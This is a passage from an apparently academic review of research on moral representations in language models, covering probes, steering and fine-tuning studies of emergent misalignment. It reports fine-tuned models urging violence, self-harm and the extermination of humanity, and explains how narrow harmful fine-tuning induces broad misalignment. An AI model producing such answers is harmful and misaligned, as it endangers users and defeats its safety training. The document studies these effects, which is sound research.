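A probe can predict a label from activations that have no influence on the model's verdict. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, and the model's score for "wrong" is twice the first. The second number is 1 when the text contains a violent verb and 0 otherwise. If most of the wrong acts in a dataset are described with violent verbs, a probe can predict the labels well from the second number alone. But changing that number would not affect any verdict.

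The probe in this example also depends on how the dataset was written, and it would fail on a collection where the wrong acts are nonviolent frauds. Researchers can check for this with a *transfer* test, which applies the probe to moral material from another source or of another kind. They need an *intervention*, such as steering, to find out whether the model uses the information. Neither test can replace the other. A probe for violent verbs would transfer to any other collection of violent stories, and a direction might change verdicts only by making the model more likely to output "yes".

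### Probes trained on one part of ETHICS and tested on another

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) tested transfer in six models with 4 to 72 billion weights. They turned the items in ETHICS into questions with two answers, A and B. They then trained a probe on each of the five parts of ETHICS and tested it on the other four, using activations from about two thirds of the way through each network.

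In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes did well on the parts they were trained on, with accuracy reaching 95 per cent on virtue and 84 per cent on utilitarianism. They did much worse on other parts. The deontology probe was right on 67 per cent of virtue items, and the commonsense probe on 51 per cent of justice items. The probes were highly confident throughout, even where their accuracy was near chance.

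The 67 per cent may be less impressive than it looks, because most of the traits in the virtue part don't fit the person in the story. In the virtue sample used in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), 88 per cent of items had the same label. If Xu and colleagues' test set was similar, a probe that always answered "doesn't fit" would score well above 67 per cent. The 95 per cent on virtue would then also be less impressive than the 84 per cent on utilitarianism, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

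### Whether the failures rule out a single good–bad dimension

Xu and colleagues argue that if models compressed ethics into one dimension running from good to bad, every probe would transfer about equally well. Because transfer was uneven, they conclude that models keep distinct representations for different ethical theories. In the dispute about descriptive structure, separate representations would fit a patchwork of local similarities better than a single pattern.

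The argument fails because the label means different things in different parts. Suppose a model has exactly one moral dimension, which scores how good or bad the text's content is, and a probe reads this score perfectly.

| Part | Question in the prompt | Expected accuracy of the good–bad probe |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Is this morally acceptable? | Near 100%, since the label follows the score |
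| Utilitarianism | Which situation is preferable, A or B? | About 50%, since both situations are in the prompt and their order is random |
| Virtue | Does this behaviour reflect this trait? | About 50%, since "rude" fits a rude act just as "polite" fits a polite one |

Transfer would be very uneven even in this model, so uneven transfer can't show that a real model has more than one moral dimension.

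The failure to transfer from commonsense to justice is harder to explain in this way, because both questions ask for something like approval. But a probe can fail on a new kind of text and still rank the items correctly. Suppose the change of format raises every score, so that unreasonable justice claims get 4 and reasonable ones get 5. These scores convert to probabilities of 0.982 and 0.993, so the probe classifies every claim as acceptable. On a balanced test set, it is right half the time and always at least 98 per cent confident, even though it ranks every reasonable claim above every unreasonable one. Xu and colleagues found this combination of high confidence and chance accuracy. They scaled the activations using averages from the training data, which would leave such a shift in place. To test whether the ranking survived, one could calculate the chance that a random reasonable claim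 outscores a random unreasonable one. Skórski and Landowska used the same kind of measure for tweets and Reddit comments.

Xu and colleagues also argue that a probe relying on surface cues would have transferred uniformly. This is true only of cues that all five parts share. If one surface cue marks unreasonable excuses and another marks unacceptable acts, a probe that learned one cue will fail on the part marked by the other.

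The failures differed between models, which the design of ETHICS alone can't explain. In the two Qwen models, probes didn't transfer between virtue and the other parts, while in a small DeepSeek model the commonsense probe failed everywhere. Xu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's Chinese training might be responsible, but Qwen is also Chinese and showed a different pattern.

Other studies give some support to a common evaluative dimension. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) uses texts from ETHICS and two other datasets, and varies the verdict independently of whether the reasoning appeals to rules or consequences. In three instruction-tuned models, one direction tracked the verdict with a correlation above 0.85 and was almost unrelated to the style of reasoning. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* covers 13 models and six moral systems. It reports that each system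 has its own direction, but that the directions lie in a small shared "endorsement subspace" and are largely interchangeable when researchers intervene. Probes can therefore distinguish moral theories even if the model uses much the same information to endorse or reject an act under each.

### What happened when Xu and colleagues rephrased and steered

After submitting their paper, Xu and colleagues ran further checks and reported that the results counted against their own interpretation. When they reworded the test items without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the old and new versions correlated only weakly. Steering the models along the probes' directions changed how often a model chose answer A over answer B but didn't make its answers more accurate.

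The paper gives no figures for either check, so we can't tell how badly the probes failed. Still, the steering result suggests that the probes had partly learned a direction for the answer letter. They read the activations at the end of a prompt that asks for A or B, where we would expect the model to be preparing to output one of those letters. A direction for the letter would predict the label whenever the model was about to answer correctly, and pushing along it would change the letter whatever the question was. Future studies could avoid this by reading the activations before the answer options appear, or by randomly swapping the meaning of A and B in every part.

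These problems also affect the study's most striking claim, that conflict between moral theories inside a model makes its answers unstable. For each scenario, Xu and colleagues computed

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

where p_d and p_u are the probabilities from the deontology and utilitarianism probes, and c = 2|p − 0.5| is each probe's confidence. If p_d = 0.9 and p_u = 0.2, then C = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. In the three models they report, C correlated at 0.29 to 0.36 with how much the model's answers varied over ten runs.

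Xu and colleagues acknowledge that difficult scenarios might cause both the disagreement and the variation. Another difficulty is that the utilitarianism probe learned to predict which of two situations is more pleasant. Its output has no clear meaning for a scenario about whether someone is excused from walking a dog that had a walk half an hour ago. A high C may therefore show only that two probes disagree about an unfamiliar format.

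### Transfer between English and Chinese

If a moral direction depends on particular English words, it should fail in another language. *The Straight and Narrow* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1 with 4,208 English and 11,014 Chinese samples. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the sentences around keywords from dictionaries of moral vocabulary. One pair, about a visit to an animal shelter, contrasts "expressed my compassion by volunteering to help them" with "expressed my apathy by ignoring the needs of the animals".

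Hu and colleagues used a probe to distinguish ten categories, the virtuous and vicious sides of five moral foundations. Its accuracy was 65.6 per cent in English and about 63 per cent in Chinese. They then trained separate probes for each category in one language and tested them in the other. The probes transferred well in both directions for sanctity violations, such as defiling a temple, but poorly in both for cheating, loyalty and defiance of authority.

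In other categories, probes transferred better one way than the other. Probes for care were about 28 percentage points more accurate when transferred from Chinese to English than from English to Chinese. For the virtuous side of sanctity, transfer from English to Chinese was more accurate, by about 30 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that the gap for care arises because the Chinese concept is broader and includes the Confucian ideal of benevolence, *ren*.

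There are simpler explanations. A shift in all the scores, like the one in the justice example, could make a probe fail in only one direction. The Chinese probes were also trained on more than twice as many sentences, though this can't explain the categories where English probes did better. Some failures come from the dictionaries. The Chinese one lists refusing bribes under loyalty, whereas English speakers would more naturally call it fairness, so a probe that "fails" on such a sentence may have classified it correctly by the English categories.

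Successful transfer from English to another language shows that a probe isn't relying on English spelling or grammar. But multilingual models tend to represent a word and its translation similarly, whatever the word means, so the same procedure might work equally well for words about cooking. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the model has a shared concept of wrongdoing or has only learned which words are translations of each other.

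### Transfer between model families

Huang and colleagues asked whether a probe trained on one model works on another. Each probe predicted a scoring model's estimate of how much a step in a model's written reasoning drew on each of five ethical theories. The probes did not predict right and wrong. Error was measured with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the predicted mix of theories matches the scored mix exactly.

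| Prediction method | Error on Llama-3.3-70B | Error on Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the same model | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| Always predicting the average mix for that step | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Probe trained on the other model | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Always predicting an equal mix | 0.199 | 0.189 |

The transferred probes did worse than a method that ignores the activations. Huang and colleagues conclude that components specific to each model dominate its ethical representations.

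The failure of a probe moved directly from one model to another can't show that the models represent morality differently, because the positions in their activations don't correspond. Suppose one model stores a moral score in its first activation and sentence length in its second, and another model stores them in the opposite order. A probe moved from one to the other would read sentence length and fail, even though both models represent the same information. Real models can differ by any rotation of their coordinates, so searching all 81 layers for the best match, as Huang and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem. A fairer test would first use non-moral text to learn a mapping between the two models' activations, then apply the moral probe through that mapping.

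### Sympathetic and condemning versions of the same event

A model's training may also affect whether it uses the information a probe can read from it. *Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), an interpretability workshop paper, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B on 100 dilemmas, with a sympathetic and a condemning version of each. Half the dilemmas came from *Attack on Titan* and half from *Game of Thrones*.

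The researchers asked the models whether the actions were justified and measured the gap between the *logits* for "yes" and "no". Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best probe for sympathetic or condemning | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average shift towards "yes" in the sympathetic version (logits) | +0.04 | +12.18 |
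| Dilemmas with a shift towards "yes" | 51% | 83% |
| Cosine between the framing and yes/no directions at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A probe could distinguish the versions in both models, but only the instruction-tuned model changed its answers accordingly. The median shift of 6.83 multiplies the odds of "yes" by more than 900, and a few very large shifts raise the average above the median. All ten instruction-tuned models in the study, from three families, shifted in the same direction on average. Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning connected an existing representation to the model's judgment.

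This demonstrates that high probe accuracy doesn't establish that a model uses what the probe detects. However, the labels here mark the tone in which a dilemma is told rather than whether the act is right. Both versions of a dilemma describe the same event, so a probe could separate them perfectly without any information about which events are wrong.

The two versions also differ in content as well as tone. In one dilemma, a man starts a massacre that will kill most of humanity. He narrates the sympathetic version and explains that every nation has agreed to exterminate his people. The condemning version is narrated by a refugee boy who dies in the massacre and has never heard of the conflict. In another dilemma, the sympathetic version is about a servant who holds a door shut to save a girl, and the condemning version is about the family that used him and left him to die. "Are these actions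 justified?" then refers to different people's actions in each version, and a careful reader might well answer it differently.

Konrad and colleagues included a control set of ten dilemmas whose two versions matched in length, style and emotional vocabulary. The average shift was still 10.78 logits, which suggests that much of the effect comes from differences in content. The exceptions also support this, since a wrongdoer was telling the story in 15 of the 17 dilemmas where the sympathetic version didn't move the model towards "yes". Some of what looks like susceptibility to framing may therefore be a reasonable response to different facts.

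#### What the framing direction has in common with other evaluations

The researchers also compared the framing direction with directions for other word pairs in the instruction-tuned model. The cosine similarity was 0.31 for "Yes" and "No", 0.17 for "acceptable" and "unacceptable", 0.16 for "True" and "False", 0.09 for "right" and "wrong", and 0.07 for "justified" and "unjustified". Neutral pairs such as "north" and "south" reached at most 0.05. Since the framing direction was most similar to the "Yes" and "No" direction, and barely more similar to the "justified" and "unjustified" direction than to neutral ones, it seems to represent something like a general readiness to affirm.

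Pleasantness alone doesn't explain the direction. Positive and negative descriptions of food, music and weather produced a cosine of 0.02 at layer 25, though it rose to 0.14 in a later layer. Also testing sympathetic and condemning accounts of a chess move or a business decision would show whether the pathway is specific to moral content.

To test for causal influence, Konrad and colleagues copied the activations at one layer from the run on one version into the run on the other. This reproduced 52 to 89 per cent of the change in the answer, depending on the direction of copying. Because the procedure copies everything at that position, including any information about the facts, it shows where the influence is but not which information is responsible. *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier project on 40 of the same dilemmas, steered along the average framing direction alone and recovered less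 than 5 per cent of the gap. The direction that best describes the difference between two sets of texts can evidently be a small part of what changes the verdict.

The null result in the base model may also depend on the prompt. A base model has no special tendency to answer a question after reading it, so its yes/no scores could stay flat even if it would use the same information to complete a sentence.

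### Steering towards virtue, and what else it changes

For each moral foundation, Hu and colleagues subtracted the average activations for vicious sentences from the average for virtuous ones. They added or removed this difference while the model completed a neutral opening, then had GPT-5 classify the completions. The table gives the percentage that GPT-5 classed as virtuous.

| Foundation | Steered towards vice | No steering | Steered towards virtue |
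|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20 | 65 | 92 |
| Sanctity | 17 | 65 | 90 |
| Authority | 17 | 55 | 87 |
| Fairness | 14 | 36 | 76 |
| Loyalty | 17 | 58 | 61 |

The effects are large, but Hu and colleagues overstate them in saying that virtuous completions exceeded 85 per cent across the foundations. Loyalty barely improved at full strength and did better at half strength, but still reached only 69 per cent.

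It is less clear that the vectors changed the model's morality. When steered towards vice, the model continued the opening "When I visited the historic temple" by writing that the narrator was disgusted by the stench, which is unpleasant but not wrong. A vector made from happy and unhappy sentences with no moral content might have similar effects, and the study doesn't include one.

Xu and Sun (2026) run a stricter test in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, comparing a vector with one built in the same way for a rival category. They made one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They built each vector by subtracting a model's activations under a neutral instruction from its activations under an instruction to apply the theory. A separate model then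 scored each response from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each theory.

Instructing a model to use one theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, and the two changes added up to between 0.75 and 1 point. When Xu and Sun added either vector instead, both scores moved in the same way, and the two vectors' effects differed by at most a few hundredths of a point. Some pairs of responses were identical.

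This happened because the Kantian and utilitarian vectors were similar. If s is their average and d is half their difference, the Kantian vector is s + d and the utilitarian vector is s − d. The distinctive part, d, made up only 5 to 8 per cent of each vector's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.84 to 0.90 between the two vectors. The shared part, s, mostly represented a request to apply some ethical theory, without specifying which. The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so it can work when the targets have less in common.

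*Where Paths Split*, by Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, reports that more targeted edits inside a model increase its reasoning in a chosen ethical framework. This is compatible with Xu and Sun's result, because Yuan and colleagues blocked particular pathways instead of adding one vector. But Xu and Sun's result is a reason for caution about steering studies that lack a rival target. The equivalent test for Hu and colleagues' care vector would be to check whether the sanctity vector makes the model just as likely to help an injured bird as the care vector does.

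### Whether models have separate machinery for moral verdicts

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) reports the intervention with the best controls. The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one respect. In some pairs the difference was moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. In others it was a matter of prudence, etiquette, beauty or evidence, and one phrase might describe skipping a safety check or interrupting a speaker. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227.

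They studied 14 base and instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion weights. In each model, they used a separate set of moral pairs to pick ten *attention heads*, the components that bring in information from earlier words. They chose heads whose output changed the model's moral answer when copied from one phrase to the other.

With the word "morally" in the prompt, these heads accounted for the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for the other normative pairs (a ratio of 1.00, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. The models also use these heads for moral verdicts on scenarios that the researchers didn't write. Removing the ten heads shrank the models' preference for acceptable over unacceptable scenarios in ETHICS by 37 to 39 per cent, while removing ten random heads shrank it by 1 to 3 per cent.

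Base models used the same heads when they only had to complete a sentence. This supports the suspicion that the framing had no effect on Gemma's base version partly because of the question format.

The heads aren't specific to norms. Without the word "morally", they carried as large a share of the effect for phrases in which something good or bad merely happens to a person. The models keep some information about which standard applies. When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models' answers matched the annotators' standard 81 to 92 per cent of the time. But removing a direction for the moral category weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested.

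This is close to the matched comparison that a test of shapelessness requires. If moral terms were uniquely unified or uniquely disorderly among evaluative terms, we might expect models to need separate mechanisms for them. But at this stage of processing, the models treat a theft much like a rude remark or an imprudent shortcut. That is somewhat encouraging for philosophers such as Väyrynen, who doubt that shapelessness is special to morality.

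The result does not rule out a patchwork, because earlier components might detect cruelty and fraud separately. Researchers could test this by disabling the components that matter most for verdicts on cruelty, then checking whether the model still recognises fraud.

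## How training in one moral domain spreads to others

Fine-tuning is another way to find out which wrongs a model groups together. Researchers train a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as giving dangerous medical advice, and check whether it also behaves worse in areas the training left out. If it does, the training must have changed something that affects both. This avoids a weakness of probing, which can find directions that have no influence on what the model does.

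### Why training spreads

Suppose a model represents a medical question as (1, 1, 0) and a financial question as (1, 0, 1). The first number marks something the questions share, and the other two mark the subject. The model's tendency to give a harmful answer is a weighted sum of the three numbers, and all the weights start at zero. One training step on a harmful medical answer adds a small multiple of the medical question's numbers to the weights, say 0.1 × (1, 1, 0). The tendency then rises by 0.2 for medical questions and by 0.1 for financial ones, although the training included no financial questions.

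If x is the training question, x′ is the new one, and their feature lists are equally long when drawn as arrows, the share of the change that spreads is

spread = (x · x′) / (x · x)

This is the cosine between the two questions, which is 1/2 here. It would be zero if the questions shared no feature. Real networks aren't weighted sums, but small changes to their weights have roughly this effect.

Spread therefore shows that the model already represented the two areas as similar in some respect, but not in which respect, because the calculation is the same whatever the shared feature is. The feature might be that somebody could get hurt, which would be a step towards a descriptive pattern, or it might just be that somebody is asking for advice.

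It also matters how different the wrongs are. Bad medical advice and bad financial advice are the same kind of wrong in two subjects. If training a model to write careless code also made it cruel, that would be much better evidence that the model groups different wrongs together.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on programming help that contained hidden security flaws. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then gave harmful answers even when the question had nothing to do with code. Some answers recommended violence to people who wanted money fast or urged users to electrocute themselves, and others called for the extermination of humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broadly harmful behaviour in a model fine-tuned only on a narrow set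 of harmful examples.

Most later studies use a similar test. Researchers ask the model eight ordinary questions, and a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, a cutoff that excludes gibberish.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect more cleanly with new datasets, which included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Their models gave coherent answers 99 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent in earlier work, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. It could be caused by a single rank-1 adapter, a small addition that leaves the model's own weights unchanged and adds one fixed direction, in varying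 amounts, to the output of one component. If such a small change makes a model behave badly in many areas, the model must already have had some way of producing those behaviours together.

### Why models learn the general lesson

A model trained to give bad medical advice also becomes misaligned in other areas, even though it could have learned only to give the bad advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why. They found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converged on the same direction for general misalignment, and that researchers could use this direction to control the bad behaviour.

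They also managed to train narrowly misaligned models by adding a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = loss on the harmful examples + λ × KL divergence from the original model

The penalty, with strength λ, discourages the model from changing its outputs where they should stay the same. So a narrow solution exists, but the general solution fitted the harmful examples better, held up better when the researchers disturbed it, and had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary text.

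A model can fit medical examples better by becoming worse at everything, possibly because a narrow solution has to recognise medical questions first, and training heavily penalises even rare failures to do so. Suppose the general solution always gives the training answer a probability of 0.8. The narrow one gives it 0.9 on 19 questions out of 20, but only 0.01 on the one it fails to recognise as medical. The average loss, −ln p, is then about 0.22 for the general solution and 0.33 for the narrow one.

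Soligo and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of grouping than spread alone is, because it shows that training favoured the general solution even though a narrow one was available. But the model may be grouping acts by the type of character who does them rather than by the type of act. According to the *persona selection model*, a hypothesis that several of these research teams discuss, a base model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training selects among them. Soligo and colleagues describe the answers as stereotypically "evil". In stories, the same villain often lies, poisons people and dreams of ruling the world, so a model could learn that these acts go together without learning anything they have in common. The grouping would then come from the moral concepts of the people who wrote the stories.

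### Whether there is one tendency or several

If fine-tuning simply turned up a single tendency to be evil, models would misbehave in a fixed mix of ways and differ only in how much. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and help with chemical or nuclear weapons. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

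Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

which is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. If deception rises from 60 to 77 per cent of answers, for example, Δ = 0.17/0.40 = 0.425.

For 12 of the datasets, control models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly got worse, so the spread came from the bad answers and not from the prompts or the fine-tuning itself.

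The average Δ across behaviours and datasets was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, the most affected model, and 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B. The two newest models changed least, Gemma-4-31B by 0.08 and Qwen3.8-27B by 0.001. Qwen may have changed so little because the training method adjusted the attention components in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Gemma became clearly more deceptive (Δ = 0.425) but little worse on the other behaviours.

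Scores on the eight standard questions predicted the average change in behaviour well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but did not predict which behaviours changed. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores. In the median pair, the largest gap between the two models on any one behaviour was 0.28, four times the gap expected from the choice of test questions. Models trained on insecure code still scored zero on average on the standard questions, but their discrimination rose by 0.18.

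This is weaker evidence against a single tendency than it seems. The pairs include different models, and one model's earlier safety training may suppress insults better while another's suppresses lies better. The same tendency would then produce different results in each. Many of the pairs also probably share a score of zero, which only means that the tendency was too weak for eight questions to detect. If 51 of the 104 fine-tuned models scored zero, they alone would form 1,275 pairs. Comparing datasets within one model would be a fairer test.

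### Spread and distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case against the idea that models have a general representation of evil. They argue that misalignment spreads in the ordinary way, from the training data to prompts that the model already represents as similar. (This is a different group from the one that reported "moral indifference".)

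They fine-tuned models on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. For testing, they took 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and kept the 822 that a model instructed to be evil could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations for every prompt and averaged those for the training prompts. They measured each test prompt's distance from the training data as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its activations and that average. GPT-5.4 then scored the fine-tuned models' answers for evilness from 0 to 100.

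Answers tended to be more evil when the prompt was closer to the training data, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. The same models had a correlation of only −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the pattern did not arise simply because the nearby prompts draw worse answers regardless of fine-tuning.

The −0.73 describes groups of prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, put them in groups of up to 20, and averaged the evilness scores in each group. This removes most of the variation between individual prompts. Suppose the relationship is linear and distance explains a share R² of the variation between single prompts. Averaging over 20 prompts at nearly the same distance divides the rest of the variation by 20, so the squared correlation between groups is

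R² / (R² + (1 − R²)/20)

With R² = 0.054, this gives an R² of 0.53, or a correlation of magnitude 0.73. The correlation for single prompts would be about −0.23. Distance may therefore predict average behaviour well while explaining only about a twentieth of the variation between prompts. The researchers used the layer with the strongest correlation in each setting, though they found the relationship in many layers.

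Distance also partly measures how open-ended a prompt is. In the three advice datasets, prompts that allow more freedom ("write me a poem") were closer to the training data than restrictive ones ("translate this sentence"). Open-ended prompts also give a model more opportunity to produce something evil. Insecure code showed no such relationship between distance and open-endedness, so open-endedness can't be the whole explanation.

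Li and colleagues present their result as removing the mystery, and it largely does. But the result still depends on how the model groups prompts, since a prompt is near the training data only if the model represents it as similar. The cosine formula predicts a decline with distance for any shared feature. The decline fits local similarities somewhat better than a general concept of wrongdoing, which should affect near and distant prompts more equally.

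#### The same content in another format

To find out what kind of similarity matters, the researchers rewrote three datasets in a different format. They turned bad medical advice into programming tasks, so that a wrong statement about who can donate blood became a function that applies the wrong rule. They did the same with a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, in which the assistant says it likes things such as out-of-tune recorder solos. They also turned insecure code into conversational advice about code. Changing the format cut misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent.

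About half the effect depended on format. Format is a surface cue if both versions are equally wrong morally, but they may not be. Telling an anxious person something false about their health is a different act from writing a faulty eligibility function, even if both contain the same error.

#### Directions that agree and directions that don't

Li and colleagues then checked whether the misalignment direction is the same across datasets. They used Soligo and colleagues' method, which compares a fine-tuned model's average activations for misaligned and aligned answers. The table gives the average cosine similarity between directions across layers.

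| Training sets | Model | Same format? | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and financial advice | Olmo-3.1-32B | Yes | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | No | −0.04 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | No | 0.18 |
| Medical advice and unpopular taste | Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen2.5-32B | No | 0.46 |
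| Medical advice and unpopular taste as code | Qwen2.5-32B | No | −0.12 |

Two of the Qwen results count most against a moral interpretation. Bad medical advice had more in common with bad taste in the same format (0.80) than with the same medical advice written as code (0.46). Bad taste, such as liking out-of-tune recorders, wrongs nobody, so training on these two datasets strengthens something broader than morality. That could be a readiness to give answers most people would dislike, which would reflect a pattern in human reactions, or a contrary character.

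Li and colleagues computed both directions after fine-tuning, from answers to other questions, so the 0.80 shows that training on bad taste and training on bad medical advice lead to similar misbehaviour. It doesn't show that the model represents bad taste as wrong. The misbehaviour may still have a moral character even though bad taste doesn't.

An intervention confirmed that the directions differ. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 per cent. The two directions are almost perpendicular, so removing the insecure-code one shouldn't reduce the medical model's misalignment much. The increase is harder to explain, and removing a random direction would show whether it has anything to do with insecure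 code.

Soligo and colleagues' finding of a shared direction therefore holds for datasets in which an assistant chats or gives advice, but not for all harmful training. This weakens the most interesting part of the original discovery, that training on insecure code leads to cruel answers. The effect is real, but it apparently doesn't work by the same mechanism as the effect of bad advice.

#### Evil instructions and random endings

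The researchers also tested the idea that fine-tuned models adopt an evil persona. Using the unfiltered prompts this time, they compared four models trained on insecure code with the same models when instructed to be evil or given eight examples of evil answers. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.75 for the fine-tuned models, −0.08 with the instruction and +0.43 with the examples. They concluded that fine-tuning doesn't simply give a model a general evil persona.

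The conclusion is right about a complete change of character. But the evil instruction had nothing to do with code, so there was little reason for its effect to depend on how close a prompt was to the code dataset. A persona learned from code might well appear more readily on prompts close to code. The correlation with the evil instruction also varied widely between models, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, which the averages don't show.

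In a last experiment, Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the eight standard questions. The meaning stayed much the same, yet the average spread in evilness between versions of a question was 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance hardly predicted these changes, with correlations from −0.12 to −0.06. A direction that the researchers fitted to evilness scores on other prompts predicted them better, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.75. Since no moral difference between the versions could justify such large changes, what these models learned is partly a response to surface cues.

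### Forgetting, voting and response length

Part of the effect might also come from further training of any kind, which may weaken earlier safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site, using either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answer to each question. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-voted ones also caused some.

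Nobody did anything wrong in the popular answers, so the model can't have generalised from wrongdoing in them. Domingues and colleagues' controls barely changed after training on good answers, so forgetting doesn't always happen. The difference between the effects of popular and unpopular answers is therefore better evidence of grouping than the total effect of the unpopular ones, though even that difference may come from how clear or polite the answers are.

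Zhang and colleagues also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions in how harmless the answers were afterwards. Like the distance results, this suggests that fine-tuning builds on similarities the model already represents. The harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers to each question also correlated weakly, at about 0.3, with the harmfulness of the base model's answers, which is what we would expect if fine-tuning partly undid the model's training as an assistant.

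In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a model becomes misaligned and recovers. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The model became misaligned in the first stage, as expected. It recovered after 40 safe examples and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

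The immunity was an artefact. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again in the last stage. Response length therefore explains much of the apparent recovery, but not the original misalignment, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. Their result still shows a risk in using fine-tuning to test for moral structure, because two sets of answers meant to differ only morally may differ in other ways that affect the model more.

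### Spreading good behaviour

If bad behaviour spreads because a model groups wrongs together, training against one kind of wrong should also reduce others. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They started with a version of Mistral-7B trained only to be helpful, which gave harmful answers to 92 per cent of the dangerous or abusive requests in HarmBench.

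They then wrote four constitutions, or lists of principles. Three express consequentialism (outcomes determine what is right), deontology (duties come first) and virtue ethics (good character comes first). The fourth describes a subordinate assistant that leaves all ultimate goals to humans, and draws on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave". For each constitution, a larger model criticised and revised answers to harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on 500 revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The harmful requests covered many categories in the "broad" version, only harassment in one narrow version, and only illegal acts in the other.

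The table gives the percentage of harmful answers. The last two columns show categories that the researchers had screened out of the narrow training data.

| Constitution | All requests: broad / harassment / illegal-acts training | Chemical and biological requests after harassment training | Misinformation requests after illegal-acts training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 4.4 / 22.0 / 9.5 | 44.3 | 13.3 |
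| Deontology | 6.3 / 22.8 / 10.2 | 36.7 | 15.2 |
| Consequentialism | 7.8 / 18.5 / 13.3 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 / 35.8 / 19.4 | 44.3 | 28.9 |
| Before safety training | 92.1 | 97.6 | 90.7 |

Training on harassment alone more than halved harmful answers about chemical and biological dangers. The effect was much stronger on harassment itself, where the virtue-ethics model gave harmful answers only 1 per cent of the time. Good behaviour seems to spread less to more distant cases, as bad behaviour does.

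#### Whether learned refusal explains it

In one training example, a user asks whether it is better to steal from a convenience store in the morning or at night. The revised answer points out that stealing is illegal and declines to help. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, and the model that judged the answers counted refusals as safe, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The 500 helpful examples discourage refusing everything, but a model could satisfy both halves of its training by refusing whatever sounds dangerous. Testing it on requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, would help show whether its refusals depend on actual harm or on wording.

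Refusal probably explains most of the fall in harmful answers. The result is still informative, because the model had to treat a request about poisons like a request to torment a colleague. But it may have grouped them as requests that assistants turn down, a category that depends on company policy and law as well as morality.

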